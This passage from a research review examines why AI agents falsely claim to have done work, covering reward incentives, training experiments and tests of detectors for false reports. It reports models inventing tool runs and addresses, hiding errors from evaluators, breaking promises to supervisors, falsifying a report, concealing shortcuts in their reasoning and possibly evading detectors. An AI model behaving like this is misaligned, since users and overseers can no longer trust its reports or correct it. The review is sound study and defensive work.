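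In the example, making a false claim earns more than doing the work if the grader detects fewer than about 27% of false claims (*k/(R + P)*). It earns more than admitting the work wasn't done if the grader detects fewer than 60% (*(R − a)/(R + P)*). Between these two rates, the agent earns most by doing the work when it can and making a false claim when it can't. A grader could therefore detect enough false claims to stop agents from skipping ordinary tasks but still reward false reports about impossible ones.

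Raising the reward for admissions can teach the agent to give up on tasks it could finish. At the original detection rate of 20%, an admission would need a reward above 0.7 to beat the false claim, which is also more than the 0.6 for doing the work. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 on impossible tasks largely avoids this problem, because it rewards admissions where the work can't be done.

A penalty above 3.5 would also make the false claim the worst choice without encouraging the agent to give up. However, the heavier the penalty, the more the grader's mistakes reduce the reward for honest work. If the grader wrongly penalized 10% of honest agents, a penalty of 3.5 would reduce the average reward for doing the work from 0.6 to 0.15, barely more than the reward for an admission.

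The file reviews in OverclaimBench resemble the example because the work was long and a reader could not easily tell which files the agent had opened. Smyth and colleagues cite research by Højmark and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest. But developers have not published the rewards they used to train the agents in OverclaimBench, so nobody outside the companies can put the real values into the example.

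### One reward for a whole attempt

An agent may take hundreds of steps, but outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't show which step made the attempt succeed or fail. Finding that step is called the credit assignment problem. According to *InT* (2026), solving it includes identifying incorrect steps in otherwise correct answers.

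A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't attempt this separation. The model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains the sentence "I checked this with Python", training makes that sentence more likely even if no Python program ran.

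However, training systematically favours such sentences only if the attempts that contain them succeed more often. This could happen if the model tends to claim a check when it is already close to the right answer, or if imagining the check helps it reason. If the sentences appear equally often in successful and failed attempts at the same problem, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. Shared credit therefore better explains why training fails to remove invented steps than why it would add them.

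Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found a pattern consistent with this. They used a language model to look for guesses, leaps and other invalid steps in mathematics solutions that reached the correct answer. Between 20% and 40% of the correct solutions from three models contained such steps. When they trained one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with invalid steps stayed at about 30%.

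Some correct answers are also partly due to luck. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took attempts that had reached the right answer, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the model redo the rest several times. For short attempts at hard problems, the new endings were right only about 74% of the time. Longer attempts were more reliable. Developers who give extra reward for short answers may therefore be reinforcing lucky guesses.

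Neither study looked for false claims about tools or actions, but they show that an outcome reward can reinforce unsound reasoning, and the same mechanism would apply to an invented action. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that scoring each step separately, which might seem to solve this, can lead to reward hacking when the scores are learned. DeepSeek's team wanted to avoid the same exploitation of graders.

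### Graders who see only part of the record

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when those people can't see everything the model did.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The second installation may fail, but the agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log contains no message about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who usually assumes it never tried will give hidden failures a better rating than visible ones. The agent then learns to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator would remove this incentive.

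Too much suspicion from the evaluator can also do harm. In another example, a successful installation prints no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, and the evaluator would rather not read long logs. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce long logs to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained to look as good as possible to the evaluator will show at least one of the two whenever its behaviour falls short of the best possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee deception, since the agent may only overjustify. It also doesn't cover agents that report their own results to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues mention this case but don't analyse it. Their example is a system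 that falsely assures a client that their investments are growing. A false final report belongs to the same case, and it may be worse, because the agent can write whatever the evaluator wants to read.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training.

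When answering questions about passages, the trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In the programming task, they were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and they learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were wrong and harder to read. Nobody had rewarded them for being misleading. The evaluators could read the whole passage and run the programs, but they had little time. An evaluator with a few minutes to judge an agent's long trajectory would have the same difficulty. However, the models invented evidence about the passages, not about their own actions.

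Halstead and Westover apply a similar argument to reasoning models that claim to have followed a procedure exactly. OpenAI trained its o-series models partly through deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns from examples of reasoning about written rules of conduct and then goes through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model that assigns the reward receives the answer but not the chain of thought. If a model has used a different method from the one the user demanded, starting again takes time, and admitting the change may lower the reward. A false claim to have used the demanded method looks like full compliance, as long as the answer is the one that method would have produced. This would explain why o3-mini claimed a complete search more often when a comment in the program made it more confident of its answer.

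Halstead and Westover also consider that the model may fail to apply its honesty rule to such an unusual request. If so, more capable models should make fewer false claims, whereas if the incentive is the cause, models with more of this training should make more. o1 made many more false claims than o1-preview, which Halstead and Westover say was trained without the reinforcement learning stage. This is only weak evidence for the incentive because the models may differ in other ways.

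### Transluce's explanations for o3

After documenting o3's invented code runs, Transluce proposed several possible causes, three of which concern the way OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models.

The simplest theory is that rewarding only correct answers encourages models to guess blindly. This explains o3's wrong numbers better than it explains o3's claim to have calculated them on a MacBook. If penalizing wrong answers made a model abstain more often, but false claims of action remained just as common among the answers it still gave, guessing would not be the cause of those claims.

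Transluce also suggests that imagining a code tool may help a model on some tasks. A model that writes out a program and then the result of each line may make fewer mistakes than one that jumps to the answer. Attempts with an imagined tool would then succeed more often, so a shared reward would make invented steps more common. The habit could carry over to tasks where the imagined output is just a guess. OpenAI describes o3 as using real tools, including Python, within its chain of thought, so real and imagined runs may look similar to the model. Researchers could test this idea by preventing a model from imagining tools during its reasoning. If its accuracy stayed the same on every type of task, the habit would have no benefit for training to reward.

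The remaining proposal is that o3 makes up accounts of its earlier work because it can't see its reasoning from previous turns. When a user asks how it got a number, it can say that it doesn't know or make up a plausible account, and training may have given it little practice at saying it doesn't know. If false accounts remained just as common when the earlier reasoning stayed in the context, its removal could not be the main cause. Missing reasoning from previous turns can't explain false claims about the current turn, such as o1-preview's invented recipe links.

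### Rival explanations

Theories based on flawed rewards are examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the reward as written but not what the designers wanted. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a computer game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly, because this earned points. Other explanations don't require a flawed reward:

| Explanation | Source of the fabrication | Observation that would count against it |
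|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The grader rewards false reports in training | False reports earn less than honest ones on the training tasks |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The model learns a habit that works in training but produces false reports elsewhere | False reports are already common, and well rewarded, on the training tasks |
| Missing tools | The model learns to work with tools that are absent in use | False reports are just as common when the tools are present and working |
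| Imitation of human text | The model writes what a person in its position might write | False reports are rare before reinforcement learning and common after it |

Goal misgeneralisation could arise without any grader error. Suppose a coding agent nearly always finishes its training tasks by running the tests, and they pass. It could learn either to report what happened or to end with "All tests pass". Both habits earn the same reward until the agent meets a task where the tests don't run.

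This can be hard to distinguish from specification gaming. Late in reinforcement learning, OpenAI observed models reasoning about how a grader would score them, sometimes incorrectly. For example, a model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that following them would earn the reward. As in specification gaming, the model is trying to satisfy a grader, but no grader rewards what it does. Its chain of thought could mention the grader in either case, so researchers would also need to know what the training rewarded to tell the two apart.

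The missing-tool explanation fits the version of o3 that Transluce tested, which had no code tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also found that training a model to use tools made it more likely to hallucinate when the right tool was unavailable. But the agents in OverclaimBench had working tools and still gave misleading reports in most of their incomplete reviews. Missing tools can't explain those reports, though they may explain many invented code runs.

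Imitation accounts well for the content of the claims, such as o3's claims to have used a laptop and made a typing error, and for the fabrications by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the WildChat logs. It explains differences in frequency less well. Transluce found more false claims of running code in the o-series models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although all of them learned from large amounts of human text. A model could still learn the wording of a false claim through imitation while the reward determines how often it makes the claim, so evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the other.

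Developers could tell these explanations apart by saving copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and testing each copy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with and without tools. If imitation is the main cause, false reports should be common even in the earliest copies. Specification gaming should increase them on the training tasks, while goal misgeneralisation should increase them mainly on unfamiliar tasks. If missing tools are the cause, false reports should increase only when the tools are absent. Outside researchers can run this experiment on open models they train themselves, but only the companies that develop the leading commercial models have the intermediate copies and training tasks needed to run it on those models.

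## Training experiments that change the reward

Researchers can test some of these theories by changing one part of a model's training and keeping the rest the same. Most published experiments use small open models and narrow tasks, partly because training large models is expensive.

### Requests for tools that the model lacks

*The Reasoning Trap* tests what models do when they lack the tool a request needs. The researchers chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT write two requests for each. In the first test, the user names a tool the model doesn't have. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to say that the right tool isn't available. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123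 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

An LLM judge counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or its output, tried to use the irrelevant tool, or answered the question. The hallucination rate therefore mixes false reports with attempted calls to missing tools. A harness would normally reject such a call, and the model could still report the failure.

The researchers then trained the Qwen model with outcome-based reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require tools. They trained one version to write out its reasoning before each call and another to call tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same. They also tried two ways of repairing the version with reasoning:

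| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Average reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained on tool tasks without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained on tool tasks with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
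| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The training with reasoning doubled the model's reward on tool tasks, but the number of requests on which it hallucinated in the first test rose from 103 to 267 out of 296. Its ability to follow instructions barely changed, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

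Every SynTool task included the tools it needed, so training never rewarded the model for saying that a tool was missing. This fits the earlier account of goal misgeneralisation, in which a habit that works in training produces false reports elsewhere.

### Training on school mathematics

The increase might have occurred just because the model had learned to call tools too often. To test this, the researchers trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates still rose steadily as the model got better at mathematics. The paper shows this rise only in a graph, so its size is hard to compare with the effect of the tool training.

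This result is more informative, because a model can't learn to overuse tools from problems that don't involve them. The researchers suggest that rewarding confident, step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. But every GSM8K problem has an answer, so the training also rewards the model for always giving one. Either habit could lead the model to invent a restaurant's address.

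The paper also compares the model's internal activity before and after training to look for a cause of the hallucinations. After the mathematics training, similarity to the original model's activity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell below 0.75 in some layers on requests for tools. After the SynTool training, however, activity changed by similar amounts on both kinds of task. The larger change on tool requests is therefore not a general pattern, and neither result shows that the changes caused the hallucinations.

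### Reasoning and reward as separate causes

The two SynTool versions had the same reward, but hallucination in the first test rose by 55 percentage points with reasoning and by only 7 without it. The effect of an outcome reward on fabrication can therefore vary. The researchers conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step rather than with reinforcement learning in general.

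The version without reasoning also learned much less, which weakens the comparison. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version with reasoning. Some of the gap in hallucination may therefore come from how much training changed each model. A fairer comparison would use copies from the two training runs that earned the same reward on tool tasks.

The fixes only partly worked. An explicit instruction not to use missing tools had almost no effect. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In the preferred responses, the model acknowledged when a tool was missing but still used tools that were available, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

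This removed about 60% of the increase in hallucination on each test, but also about half of the gain in reward. The paper calls such a trade-off unavoidable, but testing two methods on one model can't establish that. Neither method changed the reward in the original training, which could have rewarded the model for saying when a task's tools were missing.

### A reward for factual steps

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tried to reduce factual errors by rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the answer. They first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The table shows two of these comparisons, followed by a model before and after their training. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure the share of truthful answers, and in HaluEval-QA the model chooses which of two answers is correct.

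| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 35.7% |
| The same model after Li and Ng's training | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 75.5% |

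The first two pairs are released models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. Yao and colleagues found that R1 was more accurate than V3 on two other tests, so the result also depends on the test. The HaluEval-QA scores need particular caution because unfinished or badly formatted answers may explain much of the distilled model's 11.6%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low.

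To find the source of R1's errors, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of the errors came from a wrong intermediate step. The next most common were cases where the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it. In others, R1 reached the right answer and then reasoned on to a wrong one. They suspect that training allowed wrong steps because it scored only the answer. But they chose questions that R1 had failed, and finding an error in a step doesn't show what caused it.

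Their remedy is a process reward added to the usual outcome reward:

*reward = a + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n*

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning. A second model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence's score *s* is 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. If a correct answer follows four sentences, with two supported, one neutral and one contradicted, the reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25.

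The method also changes how GRPO assigns advantage, which is normally the same for every token in an attempt. Li and Ng reverse the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in successful attempts, which makes those sentences less likely, and for supported sentences in unsuccessful attempts.

The training used about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. All three trained models improved on all three hallucination tests and in mathematics. Some of these gains could come from ordinary reinforcement learning or from learning the required answer format, so a comparison with plain GRPO on the same data is stronger evidence. Li and Ng report that their method did better than plain GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and that its reasoning was more factual at a similar length. Adding the factual scores to the reward without reversing any signs was less effective.

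Li and Ng's results are good evidence that changing the reward can reduce factual errors in a small model. Their method needs reliable evidence for each question. They used Wikipedia, which can't show whether an agent ran its tests. A developer might use the agent's tool outputs instead, but Li and Ng didn't test this.

### Rewards for abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how reinforcement learning affects whether a model says "I don't know". They trained four small models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and on two sets of unanswerable questions written by people.

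In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, but the problem doesn't give the set's first number. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers, though nothing in the problem supports this. Its answer, 37, is consistent with that assumption.

Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards, even though every question included an instruction to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Only that exact phrase counted as abstaining, so a model that used other words to explain what was missing would have received the same score as one that invented an answer.

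The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable mathematics | Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
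| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Each arrow compares the ordinary training with the mixed training. Three of the models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable mathematics problems. The smallest barely learned to abstain until the researchers raised the share of unanswerable problems to 30%. Accuracy on most of the other mathematics tests fell by no more than five points.

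The reward formula suggests one reason for the loss of accuracy. If *u* is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* is the chance that the model's answer would be correct, the average reward is *u* for abstaining and *p* for answering, so the model does better by abstaining whenever *u* is greater than *p*. For example, if 10% of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain when its chance of being right is below 10%. With a larger share of unanswerable problems, abstaining is the better choice more often. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to about 45% when they made up half of the training data.

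The improvement on factual questions is harder to interpret because all the factual questions in the study were unanswerable. The answerable questions were all mathematical or scientific, so a model could score 100% on the factual questions by refusing every one. Because the training contained only mathematics, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The study would need answerable factual questions to show that a model with a score of 99% could distinguish them from unanswerable ones.

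### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer can also reward a model for giving accurate probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for choices from a fixed list of options. The model assigns each option a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reward is *c − p*, where *p* is the probability of the chosen option and *c* is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. A wrong choice therefore receives −0.9 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, but only −0.2 if the model gave it 20%.

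The paper shows that training on this reward reduces the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options. The average update is:

*Σ p(c − p)∇log p = Σ (c − p)∇p = −½∇Σ (p − c)²*

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the model increases a quantity most. An ordinary reward of 1 or 0 encourages accuracy but not calibration, so *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that it will produce overconfident models. The method suits an agent choosing between "passed", "failed" and "not run" better than one writing a long final report, because a report has no fixed list of alternatives.

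### Beliefs about what graders reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined copies of a model saved during a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

Researchers further trained copies of a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. Another version's documents reversed these preferences. If the two versions behave differently, their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader and the leadership.

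In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The early copy broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late copy, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

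The copy from late in training was more honest than the early copy when the documents said that honesty would earn the reward. Further training had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what the documents said would be rewarded, rather than reducing it in every case. A developer who rewards honest reports may get more of them, but the model could stop being honest where other behavior appears to earn the reward.

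A later copy might also respond more strongly because it learned more from the documents. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between different authorities over harmless preferences about programming style. As training went on, the model became more likely to side with the grader, while its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This makes a general improvement in learning from documents a less likely explanation. The shift toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks but mixed on others.

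The o3 study doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because no second copy of o3 went through the same training with a different reward. Another part of the paper comes closer by comparing ordinary models with versions trained to cheat on tests for reward. On one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version, compared with 2 for Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its cheating version. Training to cheat therefore made both models more sensitive to the grader's preference, by 53 points for gpt-oss-120b and 13 for Kimi K2.5.

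### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also directly affect what a model writes in its reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model and looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

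These percentages are shares of shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, so the 61% fall in shortcut language doesn't mean that it left 61% of them unmentioned.

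In a comparable run where Google hid the model's reasoning during training, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway. The model also left something out, which is different from claiming to have done work it hadn't.

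### Application to frontier agents

The large effects in small models may not carry over to leading ones. *The Reasoning Trap* also compared released models of different sizes, and most of the increases were much smaller than in its own training experiment:

| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
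| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Every reasoning version hallucinated more, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward either. Developers of large models also train on a wider range of tasks, some of which may reward abstention. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks suggests that such rewards can work in a leading model, although GPT-5 and o3 also differed in other ways.

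In small models, training that never rewards abstention can increase invented answers and tool use, and adding suitable tasks or rewards can reduce them. The size of the effect depends on the model, the training tasks and whether the model reasons before it acts, so the experiments don't support the general claim that rewarding only the final result causes fabrication. Training a leading model on the same kind of reward would probably create the same incentive, but its developer may have added other rewards that counteract it.

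None of these experiments measured how the reward affects false completion claims after long tasks, such as the file reviews in OverclaimBench. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same reviews. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second copy's grader would also check which files the agent had opened. If only the first copy learned to claim that it had finished reviews when it hadn't, the difference between the graders would be the cause.

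## Tests of methods for detecting false reports

To reward honest reports, a developer must be able to recognise false ones. Researchers have tried asking language models to judge whole runs, training simple classifiers on the wording, checking each claim against the log, and teaching models to report their own faults.

### Checking a report claim by claim

In the basic procedure, the checker splits the final report into separate claims. For each claim, it looks for the tool call, tool output or final state that would support it, and checks that this evidence concerns the same object and version as the claim. It then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

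Suppose a coding agent writes: "I corrected the date format in parser.py. All 48 tests pass. The fix is on the pull request. I changed no other files." The log shows that the agent edited parser.py, ran the tests, edited parser.py again and pushed the result to a branch that the pull request doesn't track.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It corrected the date format | An edit to parser.py that changes the format | Two such edits | Supported |
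| All 48 tests pass | A test run on the final version | 48 passes, before the second edit | Unresolved |
| The fix is on the pull request | A push to the branch it tracks | A push to another branch | Contradicted |
| It changed no other files | No command that alters another file | No such command | Supported, if the log is complete |

Running the tests again would show whether the second claim is true. A checker that skipped the version step would have accepted the claim because the log contains 48 passes. In a similar real case from Yang and colleagues, an agent said that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

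Claims about outcomes are harder to check than claims about actions, because the checker has to find the step that verified the outcome. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) extracted 20,641 claims from the final reports in SWE-chat, and 32% of them were about outcomes. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

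A language model can also apply the procedure badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted only 36%.

When a claim is about the final state of some software, a program can inspect that state directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge that read the trajectory and screenshots. But someone has to write the check for each task, which is rarely practical for one-off requests.

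A contradicted claim isn't necessarily dishonest. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) treats the verdict on honesty as inconclusive unless there is evidence of the agent's own judgement, such as an acknowledgement of a failed test in its reasoning just before the report.

### Judges and text classifiers on customer-service runs

Advani's study of false success, described earlier, also tested whether LLM judges could detect it. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge read customer-service runs, labeled whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its confidence in each label.

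Advani measured the detectors' performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

No judge scored above 0.65, even when Advani tried a checklist, step-by-step instructions, and transcripts without the agent's own messages. Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, with the closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the official task specification, including the expected actions.

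Confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs containing wording such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. An agent that has issued a refund and one that only says so may write the same closing message, so a judge that relies on the message can't tell them apart. This explains only part of the problem, however, since removing the message raised Sonnet's score, which had been 0.576, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

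Simple text classifiers did better. They had learned from labelled runs which frequencies of words and word pairs accompany false success. On tasks not in their training data, they scored between 0.83 and 0.85. A much larger neural network scored 0.83.

The labels came from phrases in the closing message, so a classifier might have learned only to recognise those phrases. Advani found little sign of this: a classifier trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on that message alone. The classifiers do, however, depend on the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their average score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

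Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with a classifier but only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's test, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of the runs.

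In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs, of which about 50 would be false successes and the rest false alarms. It would miss the other 20 false successes. Advani therefore recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to decide alone.

On the AppWorld tasks, the classifiers scored up to 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. But all the runs in the judges' test had failed, and the judges had to assess whether the agent had completed its task. A judge that correctly labeled every run a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The best judge's score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges detect false success.

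All five judges are also old models by the standards of late 2026. Advani's results are a good reason not to trust a judge's impression of a transcript, but they don't show that current models are unable to check a report.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, published in November 2026, uses GPT-6 Astra to split a coding agent's report into claims and compare each one with the session's records up to that point. Their classification of false reports guides the checks. For each claim, the detector returns a verdict, the relevant evidence and an explanation.

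They compared it with a plain request to GPT-6 Astra: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods had access to the same records. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 of the annotated SWE-chat reports described earlier.

FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain request. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found), and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The results are easier to understand as counts:

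| For every 100 unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 87 | 60 |
| Missed | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms on faithful claims | 9 | 16 |

One false report was that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only if the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the plain request didn't. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had been absent beforehand and the command normally creates it.

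As with OpenAI's traffic monitor, false alarms would make up a larger share of the alerts if false claims were rarer. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were false. If only one in 20 were, the same detector would raise about one false alarm for every two false claims it caught.

The test also left out claims that the records couldn't settle, so it doesn't show how the detector handles them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes, and that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of their classification. Checking each claim in turn may have helped even without the classification.

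They also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it. Rewarding agents for avoiding false claims could also make their reports vague. They propose testing graders with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overly cautious. A grader should give all three the same score for the work, but give only the accurate one full marks for reporting.

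### Why the two studies disagree

Advani found LLM judges little better than chance, while GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims in Yang and colleagues' study even with the plain request. The percentages measure different things, but GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than Advani's judges and had a different task. It had to find false claims and could search the record for particular evidence, whereas Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, using only the text in their prompt.

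The correct answers were also harder for the judge to find in Advani's test, because an agent could fail a task even when its closing claims were true. The judge might need to apply the airline's policy to notice the failure.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separated the effect of a model's access to an agent's steps from the effect of its instructions. The experiment inserted one fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, into each copy of correct runs from a simulated support desk. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply to the customer stayed the same. A small open model that saw only the request and the reply flagged many of these 200 runs, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

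Mohammadi then showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. The gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. Detection therefore required access to the record, but it also depended on what the model was asked to judge.

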